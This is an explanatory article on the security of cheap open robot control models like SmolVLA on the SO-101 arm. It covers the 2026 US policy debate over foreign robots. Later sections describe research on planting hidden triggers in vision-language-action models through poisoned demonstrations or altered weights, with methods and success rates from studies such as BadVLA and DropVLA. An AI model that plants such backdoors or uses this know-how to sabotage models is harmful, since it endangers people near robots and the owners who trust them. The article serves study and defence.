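# Sabotage and Misuse of Cheap Open-Source Robot Control Models, and the Security of the Robotics Supply Chain

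## How a robot comes to depend on other people's models and firmware

A robot control model is a neural network trained to turn camera images, joint positions and usually a written instruction into robot movements. Models that use both images and an instruction are called vision-language-action (VLA) models. Several laboratories and companies publish open-weight control models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and hobbyists and students now run them on arms that cost a few hundred dollars. The robots all come with firmware, the manufacturer's program for the motors, radios and on-board computers, and many robot dogs and humanoids also come with a phone app and a link to the maker's servers. The security question is how much damage any one of these suppliers could do, on purpose or through carelessness, and whether the owner would notice.

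### Buying the arm

The SO-100 is a desktop arm with six motors, the last of which works the gripper. TheRobotStudio designed it with Hugging Face, a company that runs a public site for sharing AI models and datasets. Its successor, the SO-101, has better wiring and different motors. Hugging Face said an SO-101 could be built for as little as $130, according to Hackster's launch report, *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm*. Shops charge more. In March 2026 the electronics distributor DigiKey listed an SO-101 motor kit at $276, and in May OpenELAB's *Seeed Studio SO-ARM100 Low-Cost AI Arm Servo Motor Kit for LeRobot* page listed a price of €299 with tax. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026) describes paying $415 for a preassembled SO-101, adding a $50 webcam and running the arm from an eight-year-old Raspberry Pi.

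The open-source index Ecosyste.ms lists the arm's design files under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may copy, change and sell the design. The arm therefore has no single manufacturer. Seeed and Waveshare both sell kits, and Waveshare says it is the supplier of the motor driver board that Hugging Face recommends. Whoever assembled Bercik's arm handled every part of it before he did.

The motors are Feetech servos, each with its own firmware. Following Hugging Face's *SO-101* guide, the owner installs Feetech's software kit, writes an ID number and a communication speed into each motor's permanent memory, and connects the controller board to a computer by USB. The procedure involves no phone app, account with the motor maker, or firmware update. A bare arm is simpler to secure in this respect than Unitree's robots, which have all three.

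### The model and its ancestry

The next dependency is LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software. According to *Fine-tune SmolVLA*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, LeRobot stores camera images and joint positions while the owner demonstrates a task, feeds that data to the model during training, and then connects the trained model to the robot arm. Installing LeRobot also installs Python packages that other people maintain. Bercik left the installation to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adding a supplier that few owners would think to count.

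The base model in this case is SmolVLA, which is a small download. Its Hugging Face repository, *smolvla_base*, consists mainly of one 907-megabyte file that stores the model's 450 million parameters at about two bytes each. Nobody can tell what the arm will do by reading these numbers. The file is in the safetensors format, which holds numbers and no program code, and Hugging Face labels it "Safe". That label concerns malicious code in the file, so it doesn't show whether the model will move the gripper safely.

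The licence takes some effort to find. A user called hongjianfan asked for one in *Open source License info* after finding none in the model card, while a third-party catalogue entry, Mixpeek's *smolvla_base*, carries an Apache 2.0 tag. Owners also need to check the account as well as the model name, because a user called qualiaadmin published a fork of Hugging Face's *smolvla_base* under the same name. The fork was openly labelled and such copies are ordinary practice, but an owner who picks the wrong account gets whatever parameters that account holder put there.

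SmolVLA itself depends on existing models and public data. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) started from SmolVLM-2, a model for images and text that combines an image encoder called SigLIP with a language model called SmolLM2. They then trained the result on 481 datasets that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face, containing 22,900 episodes (recorded demonstrations of a task) in total. They chose the datasets by robot type, number of episodes, data quality and frame coverage, and did not consider who had contributed them. Many of the written task descriptions were missing or as vague as "Hold" and "Up", so the team used another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, to write new ones.

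An owner who skipped the strangers' data would have a less reliable robot. In the team's own tests on three real tasks, average success was 51.7% without these community datasets and 78.3% with them.

### Fine-tuning

A downloaded base model does not yet fit the owner's table, cameras and task, so the owner fine-tunes it, which means training it further on their own demonstrations. The owner records these by moving a second, "leader" arm by hand while the working arm copies it. Hugging Face's *Finetune SmolVLA* guide recommends starting with about 50 recorded demonstrations, or episodes. Hugging Face tried 25 and got poor performance. Training takes roughly four hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Owners without one can rent time on Google Colab, using a ready-made notebook from Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* with optional logging to another company, Weights & Biases.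 Consumer hardware also works. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned the model for an SO-101 on a workstation with an RTX 5070 Ti, using 320 episodes of 15 seconds each.

Recording hundreds of episodes by hand is tedious, so an owner may add other people's recordings instead. Calibration makes this feasible by giving arms of the same design matching position values, so a demonstration from a stranger's SO-101 makes sense on the owner's. Bühler and Schutera point out that nothing guarantees the integrity of these contributors.

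For each recorded moment, the training software compares the movement the model predicts with the movement in the recording and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. It does not check whether the recorded movement was sensible. In the set-up that Shukor and colleagues describe, training changes only the roughly 100 million parameters of the "action expert", the part that produces movements, and leaves the other 350 million unchanged.

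### One turn of the control loop

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a vial and place it in a rack. A wrist camera and a camera over the workspace each supply an image. SmolVLA's encoder reduces each image to 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. SmolVLA also converts the instruction into tokens and adds one for the joint state, which is the measured positions of the six motors. To save time, the tokens pass through only the first 16 layers of the language model, half the total, and the result goes to the action expert.

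The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a true action sequence A from a demonstration and blends it with random noise ε:

blend = τ × A + (1 − τ) × ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions. The network receives the blend and the tokens from the images, instruction and joints, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the true actions. When the model runs, it starts from pure noise and refines it into a clean action sequence in ten steps. The output is 50 future actions, each a set of six joint targets, so 300 numbers in all. LeRobot sends these sets to the motors one after another, and the firmware in each motor moves it to its target.

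At 30 actions a second, the rate Shukor and colleagues use in their timing analysis, a sequence of 50 actions lasts about 1.7 seconds. In their tests on real arms, the model received new images only after the arm had finished the whole sequence, so the queued commands would not change if someone's hand entered the workspace partway through. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) also uses 50-step sequences, with SO-100 recordings.

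Asynchronous inference, as Shukor and colleagues call it, lets a robot use new images to choose its next actions before it finishes the current sequence. A program on the robot's computer sends images to a separate model server and requests the next sequence early, for instance when fewer than 35 of the 50 actions remain. The server can be a more powerful machine elsewhere, which suits owners whose robots have weak computers. The drawback is that movement commands now arrive over a network, and researchers have disclosed a flaw in LeRobot's model server.

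### Who controls each link

The table follows the chain from the model to the later updates. It includes phone apps and makers' cloud services because other robots have them, although the SO-101 guide involves neither.

| Link | Who controls it | What a malicious party there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The SmolVLA team and, upstream, the makers of SmolVLM-2 and its parts | The parameters, and through them the movements, perhaps only under a chosen condition |
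| Dataset | Anyone who uploads recordings | Images, instructions or actions in some of the episodes |
| Training software | LeRobot's maintainers, the authors of the packages it needs, the provider of any rented computer | The finished model, and files or passwords on the training computer |
| Download site | Hugging Face, and whoever holds the uploader's account | Which file arrives under a given name |
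| Model server | The owner or a hosting company | The action sequences on their way to the arm; the same party can also copy the camera images |
| Firmware | Feetech for these motors; the robot's maker on most finished products | How the motors carry out a command, including limits on speed and force |
| Phone app | The robot's maker | Commands, Wi-Fi passwords, the pairing of phone and robot |
| Maker's cloud service | The maker and its hosting company | Remote commands, and what happens to telemetry, the data that the robot sends back |
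| Updates | Whoever can publish a new version of any item above | Any of the above, after the owner has checked the original |

These positions give a saboteur different amounts of reach. A model file that holds only numbers can produce bad joint targets, but it cannot open a network connection or read the owner's disk. A malicious software package can do both, and can also replace the model. Firmware sits beneath the model and the software, and if a motor doesn't follow its commands, even a sound model cannot compensate. The model offers the least reach, but sabotage is easier to hide there. Small robot models often fail in normal use (an average success rate of 78.3% was good), so a vial dropped because of sabotage looks like any other dropped vial.

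Attackers also differ in when they can act. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a VLA model into data collection, training and running the finished model. Someone who uploads a dataset acts only at the first stage. Syeda and Elmahallawy assume this kind of attacker, who alters some of the demonstrations before fine-tuning but cannot change the model's architecture or the software that later runs it.

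### Four kinds of threat

Discussions of robot security often conflate several problems, including deliberate sabotage and accidental vulnerabilities. In deliberate sabotage, someone who helps make a component builds the harm into it. For example, a contributor might upload altered demonstrations, or an engineer might hide a command in the firmware. An accidental vulnerability is an unintended flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as a password check that a developer forgot to add to a model server.

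Remote hijacking means taking control of a robot over a network. The hijacker may exploit a sabotaged component or an accidental flaw, so a successful hijack is poor evidence of the manufacturer's intent. In repurposing, a person fine-tunes or instructs a sound model to do a harmful task and runs it on their own robot, so nothing needs to be sabotaged or flawed.

The remedies also differ. A patch fixes a vulnerability, but repurposing a model doesn't depend on a flaw that could be patched, and the publisher cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded. Vetting suppliers may keep out a saboteur, but it does much less to prevent careless code from a well-meaning supplier.

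### Two things called a backdoor

A model backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that stays hidden until a trigger appears, the trigger being a word, an object, an image pattern or a pose of the robot. The usual way to plant one is data poisoning, the adding or altering of training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves; Li and colleagues note that all the VLA backdoors before theirs used it. In their formal description the attacker mixes M altered examples with N clean ones, which gives a poisoning rate of M/(N + M), and ordinary training then minimises a sum:

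error on the clean examples + error on the altered examples

The first term keeps the model good at its normal task, and the second trains it on the hidden one. The owner who runs the training plants the hidden task without knowing it. Li and colleagues distinguish this from an adversarial attack, in which the attacker feeds an unaltered model misleading input while it runs, such as a printed patch in the camera's view.

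A device backdoor is an undisclosed way into the robot's computers, such as a hidden account or an undocumented remote service. It exists as code or settings, so an examiner looks for it in the firmware and the network traffic. It can be used for spying even when the robot does not move. Replacing the robot's model with a clean one does not remove it, and reinstalling the firmware does not remove a backdoor in the model. A claim that a robot "has a backdoor" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the backdoor is in the device or the model.

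The term "open" also needs care. Shukor and colleagues complain that many VLA developers share only the weights and withhold the details of training. They released SmolVLA's code and training data too. With only the weights, a buyer can run the model and test how it behaves. With the data, a buyer can also search the episodes for anomalies, and with the code, repeat the training, though this takes substantial computing power (the whole project used about 30,000 GPU hours). Releasing all three still does not prove that the published weights came from the published data. To establish that, the buyer needs provenance, a verifiable record of who made the model and what was done to it. Repeating the training is a weak substitute because two runs rarely produce identical parameters, even without tampering.

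## Four views of the danger and of what to do about it

In March 2026 a House subcommittee heard evidence on Chinese AI and robotics, and in July the Trump administration declared foreign-made mobile robots a national security risk. There are four views in the debate around these events. The first is that robots made abroad, above all in China, should be excluded. The second is that the danger comes from insecure engineering, wherever it happens, and that every maker should have the same duties. The third is that open models and open robots are preferable because outsiders can inspect them. The fourth is that the US government has overstated the danger or is using it to protect American industry. Many people hold two of these views at once, and several of the most prominent sell robots or robot data.

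### Excluding robots made abroad

On July 27, 2026, an interagency body convened by the White House sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a National Security Determination on robots. The next day the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, so new models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that it cannot change the list on its own and must carry out what the security agencies determine, so the reasoning behind the listing comes from those agencies.

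Their first argument is about supply, and would hold even if every imported robot were secure. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), the agencies found that a handful of countries increasingly dominate the manufacture of advanced robots and their actuators, grippers, batteries and sensors. Some of those countries have shown they will disrupt American supply chains during a dispute.

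The second argument concerns cybersecurity. Robots connect to networks and accept updates over the air, and many carry sensors that can map a building in detail. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that hostile parties could use the data to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also noted that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. A government there could exploit a flaw that the robot's owner doesn't know about.

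In written testimony for the House hearing on March 17, 2026, Rush Doshi argued that if a Chinese robot maker runs its robots' cloud service and sends out their updates, Beijing can demand the access this gives the company. Doshi is a China scholar at Georgetown University and the Council on Foreign Relations who served on the National Security Council until 2024. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help with intelligence work. Doshi says the authorities can invoke it at any time, without going through a court, and that the company is forbidden to reveal that they have done so. The Encryption Law obliges companies to hand over their encryption keys.

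Doshi cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, as evidence that Beijing might want to use such access. American agencies and their allies believe that such state hackers have positioned themselves inside US infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt those networks in a crisis. This is good evidence of willingness to sabotage, but weaker evidence about robot makers, because according to The Decoder the attackers hijacked privately owned routers, which doesn't require the manufacturer's help.

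Michael Robbins heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade association whose members include American robot makers. In his testimony, he said in one passage that Chinese law compels companies to give state intelligence services "unfettered access" to their data and systems, and in another that companies "may be required to cooperate". The weaker wording describes a legal power, which is enough to worry a careful buyer. The stronger wording implies something about how often Beijing uses that power, but the robot incidents that Robbins and Doshi cite are security flaws, undocumented access and data transfers, not orders from Beijing to robot makers.

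Matthew Malchano, vice president of software and security officer at Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, told the subcommittee that a buyer can find it "practically impossible to rule out" tampering by the manufacturer. An attacker who controlled a capable robot would have "eyes and hands" inside a sensitive site and could halt a security patrol or interfere with a production line.

Boston Dynamics has a large commercial interest in this conclusion. Malchano said that Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022 and that cheaper Chinese brands, particularly Unitree, have since taken it over. In June, Fiorillo (2026), the company's chief legal officer, repeated the sentence about tampering almost word for word to another House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, alongside a complaint that researchers had found the Chinese robots "good enough" and much cheaper.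 This interest doesn't make the argument wrong. But it is hard to rule out tampering by any manufacturer, including Boston Dynamics, so the case against Chinese makers in particular has to rest on Doshi's legal point or on evidence of what those makers have done.

Only the witness from Scale AI raised sabotage of the model itself. Fenkell (2026), in *Statement by Max Fenkell*, said that, by Scale's internal estimates, China holds roughly 90% of the commercial market for robotics training data and produces it at 60% lower cost. He warned that American companies that train on this data risk "data poisoning" and "backdooring". He asked Congress to have the security agencies investigate Chinese robotics data, which competes with the data Scale sells.

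Fenkell's source for "backdooring" is a Cybernews article about a robot vacuum made by the Chinese company DJI. Doshi describes what appears to be the same case, in which a software engineer building his own remote-control app found that he could access the cameras, microphones and maps of about 7,000 other people's vacuums in 24 countries. That was a flaw in DJI's servers and had nothing to do with poisoned training data. The case shows how easily people arguing about policy can confuse a device backdoor, a model backdoor and an ordinary vulnerability.

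This view has support in both parties. In June 2026, two Republicans and a Democrat introduced the GUARD Act, which would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from China and other countries (The Washington Times, 2026). In an earlier bipartisan letter, lawmakers called remote access the "most urgent risk" of Unitree's robots, according to California Insider's *Bipartisan lawmakers call for federal investigations into Chinese robotics company*.

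Robert Little, a robotics adviser interviewed for the trade publication The Robot Report in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), said the administration looks beyond the companies that have given cause for concern because it sees the risk in Beijing's authority over every company operating in China. That explains a ban on Chinese robots, but the July listing covers robots from every foreign country, including allies. The supply argument explains that breadth better than Doshi's does. The listing also leaves out part of what concerns Fenkell, because coverage depends on where the hardware comes from, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). An American-built robot could run a model trained on Chinese data without being covered.

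### Putting the same duties on every maker

The second view starts from a point Malchano himself made, that researchers had found clear gaps in the security of Chinese robots and that these gaps expose users to third parties even if nobody intended an attack. If that is the danger, the maker's nationality matters much less. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take full control of a robot wirelessly and then spread to other Unitree robots in range. A thief or a student could do this as well as a spy could. Beijing arguably has the least need for such a flaw because, on Doshi's account, it can simply instruct the company.

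The vacuum case supports the same conclusion. The engineer in Doshi's account was trying to control his own vacuum and accidentally reached thousands of others. Requiring every manufacturer to check who is requesting a camera feed before its servers release it would directly address this problem. A rule about where robots are made would help only if domestic manufacturers wrote better server software, and an anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News asked whether anyone had ever shown that they do.

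The European Union has gone furthest in this direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for connected products wherever their makers are based. The American exemption process, by contrast, has no security questions, according to findings by The Verge that The Decoder relates. Applicants are asked where the robot was designed and built, and are asked to commit to producing in the United States. Sidley adds that they must disclose their ownership, their suppliers and the origin of the onboard software. Those answers would help an official judge who could influence the maker, but not whether the robot has a Bluetooth flaw like the one that Makris and Finisterre found.

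Some supporters of the ban have made statements that partly fit this view. Fenkell told the House subcommittee that AI rules should govern "outputs, not inputs", with third-party testing to check compliance, but in the same statement also asked for an investigation of Chinese training data, which is an input. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, Piero Tozzi of the America First Policy Institute said that no foreign-made robot should enter the market without meeting "the highest security standards". He did not extend the demand to American robots, although someone who thinks insecure engineering is the problem would do so.

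Doshi replies that no contract or technical safeguard can reliably overcome a legal duty to cooperate with an intelligence service. Uniform duties therefore protect much better against carelessness than against sabotage. A security standard helps when a maker wants to comply but sometimes fails. A maker acting under secret orders could pass the test and then deliver something else in a later update, and a law that forbids it to tell customers about flaws would conflict with any duty to report them.

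### Preferring robots that outsiders can inspect

Advocates of openness respond to Malchano's problem by arguing that a buyer who cannot rule out tampering by the manufacturer should be able to read the software, replace it, and disconnect the robot from the manufacturer.

People who use such machines state this view most bluntly. On Hacker News, one commenter proposed a law, covering domestic products too, that would require open firmware and let owners install their own. Another, who claimed to own an advanced legged robot, was uneasy about how much "black-box software" it contained and asked why the government had not just required an open-source software stack. Both opinions are anonymous, and the second commenter also had an interest in the matter, having found almost no good American legged robots to buy for research. Still, the proposal would apply to Chinese and American makers alike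 and leave the cheap hardware on the market.

Hugging Face has built its robotics work along these lines. The SmolVLA team published the model's code and training data as well as its weights, and the bare SO-101 arm needs neither a phone app nor an account with the motor maker. The arm has no cloud service from the maker through which a government could reach it. This is a stronger guarantee than a company's promise about where it keeps its data. Hugging Face hosts open models and helped design the arm, so it gains when either spreads.

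Openness is less useful for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can read the code of an open login system and see that it accepts a hidden password, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. An open model still has an advantage over a closed one, because outsiders can search its training data and test it without the developer's permission. However, those searches and tests might not find deliberate sabotage.

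Running a robot offline cuts off remote commands and telemetry, but it has a similar limit. Another commenter on Hacker News objected that a robot that sees and hears can receive instructions without the internet. A model backdoor with a visible trigger would work offline for the same reason.

Robbins regards Chinese open-weight models as part of the threat. In his testimony he argued that Chinese laboratories copy American models, lose the safety restrictions in the process, and give away the results to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. His examples were language models such as DeepSeek's, so his argument only partly applies to robot control models. He still disagrees with advocates of openness, who would judge a Chinese open-weight model by what outsiders found in it. Robbins would object to relying on the model even if they found nothing wrong.

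Others want both openness and the exclusion of foreign robots. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the July listing and expresses hope that American manufacturers will use the protected market to build "secure, affordable, and open robot platforms". The listing does not require these platforms to be open.

### Doubting the danger, or the motive

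China's government rejects the security case. The day after the listing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing has always opposed what she called the American practice of abusing national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Liu's CNN report, *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*. She promised "necessary measures" to defend the companies and said protectionism would harm American businesses and consumers without making the United States more competitive. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the US government to "stop smearing Chinese companies", according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

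Beijing has a clear interest in the matter, since Chinese companies accounted for 90% of humanoid shipments worldwide in 2025 and the United States was their biggest overseas market, according to figures in Liu's report. Mao's reported remarks do not answer Doshi's argument, because Mao did not discuss the intelligence law or the flaws in Unitree's robots. Unitree has been more specific, stressing that its robots' data stays in the United States, according to The Decoder. But Doshi cites research that found the company's humanoids sending data to servers in China every five minutes.

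Analysts outside government make a more measured case. Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade at Myongji University in South Korea, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States has grounds to regulate Chinese technology for security and privacy. But China leads in robots, so he thought the measure was "most likely about closing the technology gap and protecting the domestic industry". Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research, whom Liu interviewed, expected Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics to benefit greatly. He also doubted the timing was accidental, because several Chinese humanoid makers were preparing to go public.

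Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, and Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis focused on the harm the ban could do to American robotics when they spoke to Demaitre. Stieler expected it to cut American start-ups and researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable alternatives existed. He pointed to drones, where years of restrictions on DJI have not produced a competitive American maker for the mass consumer market. Scriven thought the ban more likely to hold back American humanoid companies than to help them. Their evidence helps in judging whether the ban's benefits outweigh its harms, but neither man was assessing whether a Chinese robot is safe to have in a factory. Stieler granted that restrictions can reduce exposure.

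The charge of protectionism has explicit support, since the supply argument is one of the determination's two stated grounds. According to Sidley, foreign makers that want an exemption must state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. In the FCC's collection of statements, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics praised a policy "in support of the domestic robotics industry and national security". Executives of American robotics companies had already asked Congress for federal money, new legislation and simpler regulation at the March hearing, CyberScoop reported. This evidence establishes that industrial policy is one of the aims, but not that the danger is invented, because the same measure can protect an industry and respond to a real threat. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* takes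 roughly that position, reporting the complaint about "market protectionism" while saying the risk deserves action.

The better argument that officials have overstated the danger comes from their own evidence. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the three incidents they cited. One was the vulnerability that exposed thousands of household robots. Another was the September 2025 exploit against Unitree's robots, which raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet" that spreads from machine to machine. The last was an April 2025 report of a potentially pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs that gave remote access to their cameras and controls. All three concern access to the robot, and none involved a sabotaged control model. The first two were flaws that outsiders could exploit, and K&L Gates describes the third only as "potentially" pre-installed,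 which leaves open whether it was deliberate.

Real incidents support the agencies' claim that people can take over robots remotely, but these incidents are no evidence that anyone has hidden a harmful behaviour in a robot's model. The list includes no such case, though this proves little, because an owner could mistake a triggered backdoor for an ordinary failure.

### Where the views fit together

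A university laboratory buying a robot dog could act on the first three views at once. It could refuse Chinese models for work near sensitive equipment, test every model against the same security checklist, and choose one whose software it can replace and run offline. The fourth view would mainly affect how much the laboratory was willing to pay for these precautions.

Many of the people in the debate combine views. Malchano thinks Chinese manufacture raises the risk and that flaws matter even without hostile intent. Kim accepts the security grounds and suspects an industrial motive. Someone who wants uniform duties could include an open-firmware requirement, as the forum commenter proposed, and still bar a particular supplier from a military base. Even Doshi's March recommendations were more selective than the July listing. He suggested that the FCC might consider broad prohibitions with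 an approved list for suppliers from allied countries, though he also welcomed the listing and called it significant support for American robotics.

The two sides disagree most about what would reassure them. Suppose a Chinese company published its firmware, passed an independent test and sold a robot dog that worked without its servers. Supporters of uniform duties and of openness would have much of what they asked for. Robbins would still object to American dependence on a subsidised Chinese supplier, and Malchano could still say that the manufacturer might have tampered with something the testers missed. A critic of the ban could ask why an American robot with closed firmware and no independent test should be allowed into the same market.

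### Where they part

Much of this disagreement comes down to six questions of fact:

- Does sabotage of a robot model work? Fenkell's warning about poisoned data matters most if hidden behaviour survives when a buyer fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations, and if it causes more than a clumsy failure.
- Can a buyer find it? The case for openness is much stronger if inspection catches sabotage in models as well as in code. The case for excluding suppliers is stronger if it doesn't.
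- Is the model the likeliest route? An attacker who can already take control through Bluetooth, a cloud service or a software package may have little reason to spend months on poisoning a dataset.
- Do the known flaws show intent? An undocumented remote service could be a deliberate way in for a government, or a support tool that engineers forgot to secure.
- Does openness aid misuse? The freedom to inspect and retrain a model also lets someone retrain it for a harmful task.
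- Does origin predict risk? Doshi's legal argument gives a reason to expect that it does for China. Testing that expectation would mean comparing Chinese robots with American, European and Japanese ones that researchers have examined just as closely.

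## Whether a hidden trigger can be planted in an open robot model and survive retraining

Fenkell's warning about poisoned training data depends on a saboteur being able to hide a behaviour in a robot model that survives the buyer's retraining. Researchers have planted such behaviours repeatedly since 2025, mostly in simulators but also on real arms, including the SO-101. They disagree about whether the behaviours survive retraining. Survival seems to depend on which part of the model holds the trigger, and therefore on how much access the saboteur had.

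### Poisoned demonstrations and altered weights

A saboteur needs little more than an account on a dataset-sharing site to upload altered demonstrations and wait for someone to train a model on them. The saboteur doesn't choose the model, the number of training steps or the other training data, and may never find out whether the model learned the trigger.

Alternatively, the saboteur can train the trigger into the model's weights (its parameters) and publish the altered model. A company that trains models for customers could do the same before delivering them. With this method, the saboteur can choose which parts of the model to change and test the trigger before release. The difficulty is getting people to use the model, which requires a trusted name, a stolen account or a customer.

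Both routes depend on the model learning a rare trigger without losing its ordinary skill. Suppose a training set has 320 normal episodes and three in which the arm does something else. If nothing in the images or instructions distinguished the three, the model would do best by compromising, with about 99% of the normal movement and 1% of the other. It would become slightly worse at everything. A trigger gives it a better option, which in simplified form is:

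movement = normal movement + g × (attacker's movement − normal movement)

Here g is the network's response to the trigger, close to 0 when the trigger is absent and close to 1 when it is present. When g is 0, the second term disappears. Normal examples never contain the trigger, so learning the attacker's movement doesn't increase the error on them, and training doesn't discourage it. A real network spreads this response over many parameters instead of having a single g.

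The number of poisoned episodes also understates how many poisoned examples the model trains on, because every frame of an episode is a training example. The community datasets behind SmolVLA average about 460 frames per episode, so three poisoned episodes of that length would supply about 1,400 examples of the planted behavior.

### Three poisoned episodes on an SO-101

The experiment closest to a hobbyist's situation came from Bühler and Schutera in July 2026. They taught an SO-101 to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes, 320 for training and 80 held back. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps, then trained three versions of that model for another 40,000 steps with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added.

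Bühler and Schutera made poisoned episodes by editing clean recordings, with no extra work on the robot. In each one, they repeated the first image for the full length, put a trigger word at the start of the instruction, and replaced every movement with one fixed arm position. If the model learned this association, the trigger word would send the arm to that position regardless of the brick.

They ran each version 120 times. They used three wordings of the instruction, each without the trigger word and with it at the front, middle or end, and made ten attempts at each combination. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

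| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the trigger word (30 rollouts) | Success with the trigger word (90 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm went to the fixed position whenever the word appeared anywhere in the instruction, even though the word had always come first in training. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as it should but usually failed to finish. Bühler and Schutera also compared the predicted joint positions with those in the 80 held-back recordings and scored the match from 0 (the worst they saw) to 1 (the closest). When the word was present, the version with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 and the version with three scored 0.17.

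The version in the first row was trained without any poisoned episodes, yet the strange word alone cut its success rate by nearly half, to 27.8%. So about half of the fall from 50% to 6.7% would have happened without any sabotage. The three-episode result is more convincing because the arm failed all 90 times and the model's predictions matched the planted position.

The steady 50% success rate is limited evidence that ordinary skill was unharmed. Bühler and Schutera ran only 30 rollouts per version, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. They also trained each version only once, with one trigger word, one task and one arm. They attribute the low baseline to random brick positions, the time limit, modest computing power, and slight shifts in the cameras and motors.

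Bühler and Schutera then asked what the same attack would take against SmolVLA's community data. At the same rate of three in 323, or about 1%, an attacker would need roughly 230 of the 22,900 episodes and could make them from existing recordings. Fewer might be enough, since a study of language models that they cite found that about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of very different sizes. They leave open whether robot models behave similarly. If so, a larger dataset offers little protection. They also did no clean training after the poisoning, although owners in this scenario would fine-tune the poisoned base model on their own clean demonstrations.

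### From a failed task to a chosen movement

Sending an arm to a fixed position is crude sabotage, and other researchers have produced more varied effects or made the trigger harder to notice. *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail at its task. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the gripper open at a moment the attacker chooses. BackdoorVLA (Li and colleagues) makes the arm carry out a different task from start to finish. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, so nothing unusual appears in the picture or the instruction.

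Most of these tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator with four commonly used groups of tabletop tasks called Spatial, Object, Goal and 10. OpenVLA is an open-weight VLA model with seven billion parameters, about 15 times as many as SmolVLA. SpatialVLA and π0-fast are also openly available. The real arm in the table's second and third rows is a Franka, a research arm with seven joints.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Where the team tested it | Result with the trigger present |
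|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*: the task fails | The weights and the whole training process | OpenVLA in LIBERO; SpatialVLA in a second simulator, SimplerEnv | With a mug as trigger, OpenVLA's task success was 0–5%, against 95–100% without it |
| DropVLA, by Xu and colleagues: the gripper opens | Some of the demonstrations, and an object or mark in the camera's view | OpenVLA in LIBERO; π0-fast on a Franka | The gripper opened within 0.05 seconds in 98.67% of simulated attempts, with 0.31% of episodes poisoned; the attack worked in 20% of 200 real trials, with 4% poisoned |
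| BackdoorVLA, by Li and colleagues: the arm does another task | Some of the demonstrations, plus an object in view and a phrase in the instruction | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast in LIBERO; π0-fast on a Franka | The arm carried out the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of simulated attempts and 50% of real ones, with 4% poisoned |
| State Backdoor, by Guo and colleagues: the task fails | Some of the demonstrations, and the arm's pose before it starts | Five models, including SmolVLA and OpenVLA, on five real tasks with an SO-101 | About 90% attack success, where success means that the task fails |

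In BadVLA, the attacker plants the trigger in two stages. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images, so that normal pictures produce almost the same internal signals as before and pictures with the trigger produce very different ones. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on normal data. Because the rest is never trained on the signals the trigger produces, the arm starts normally when the trigger appears, then gradually drifts off course along a path the attacker doesn't choose.

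*BadVLA* argues that simple data poisoning does not work on robot models. In its test, pairing a trigger with random actions left OpenVLA unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger. Later experiments contradict this as a general rule, possibly because their poisoned examples were more consistent. Bühler and Schutera always paired the trigger word with the same position. Xu and colleagues changed an unbroken run of steps after the trigger appeared. OpenVLA trains on short, overlapping stretches of movement, so isolated changes would have taught it contradictory actions for the same moment.

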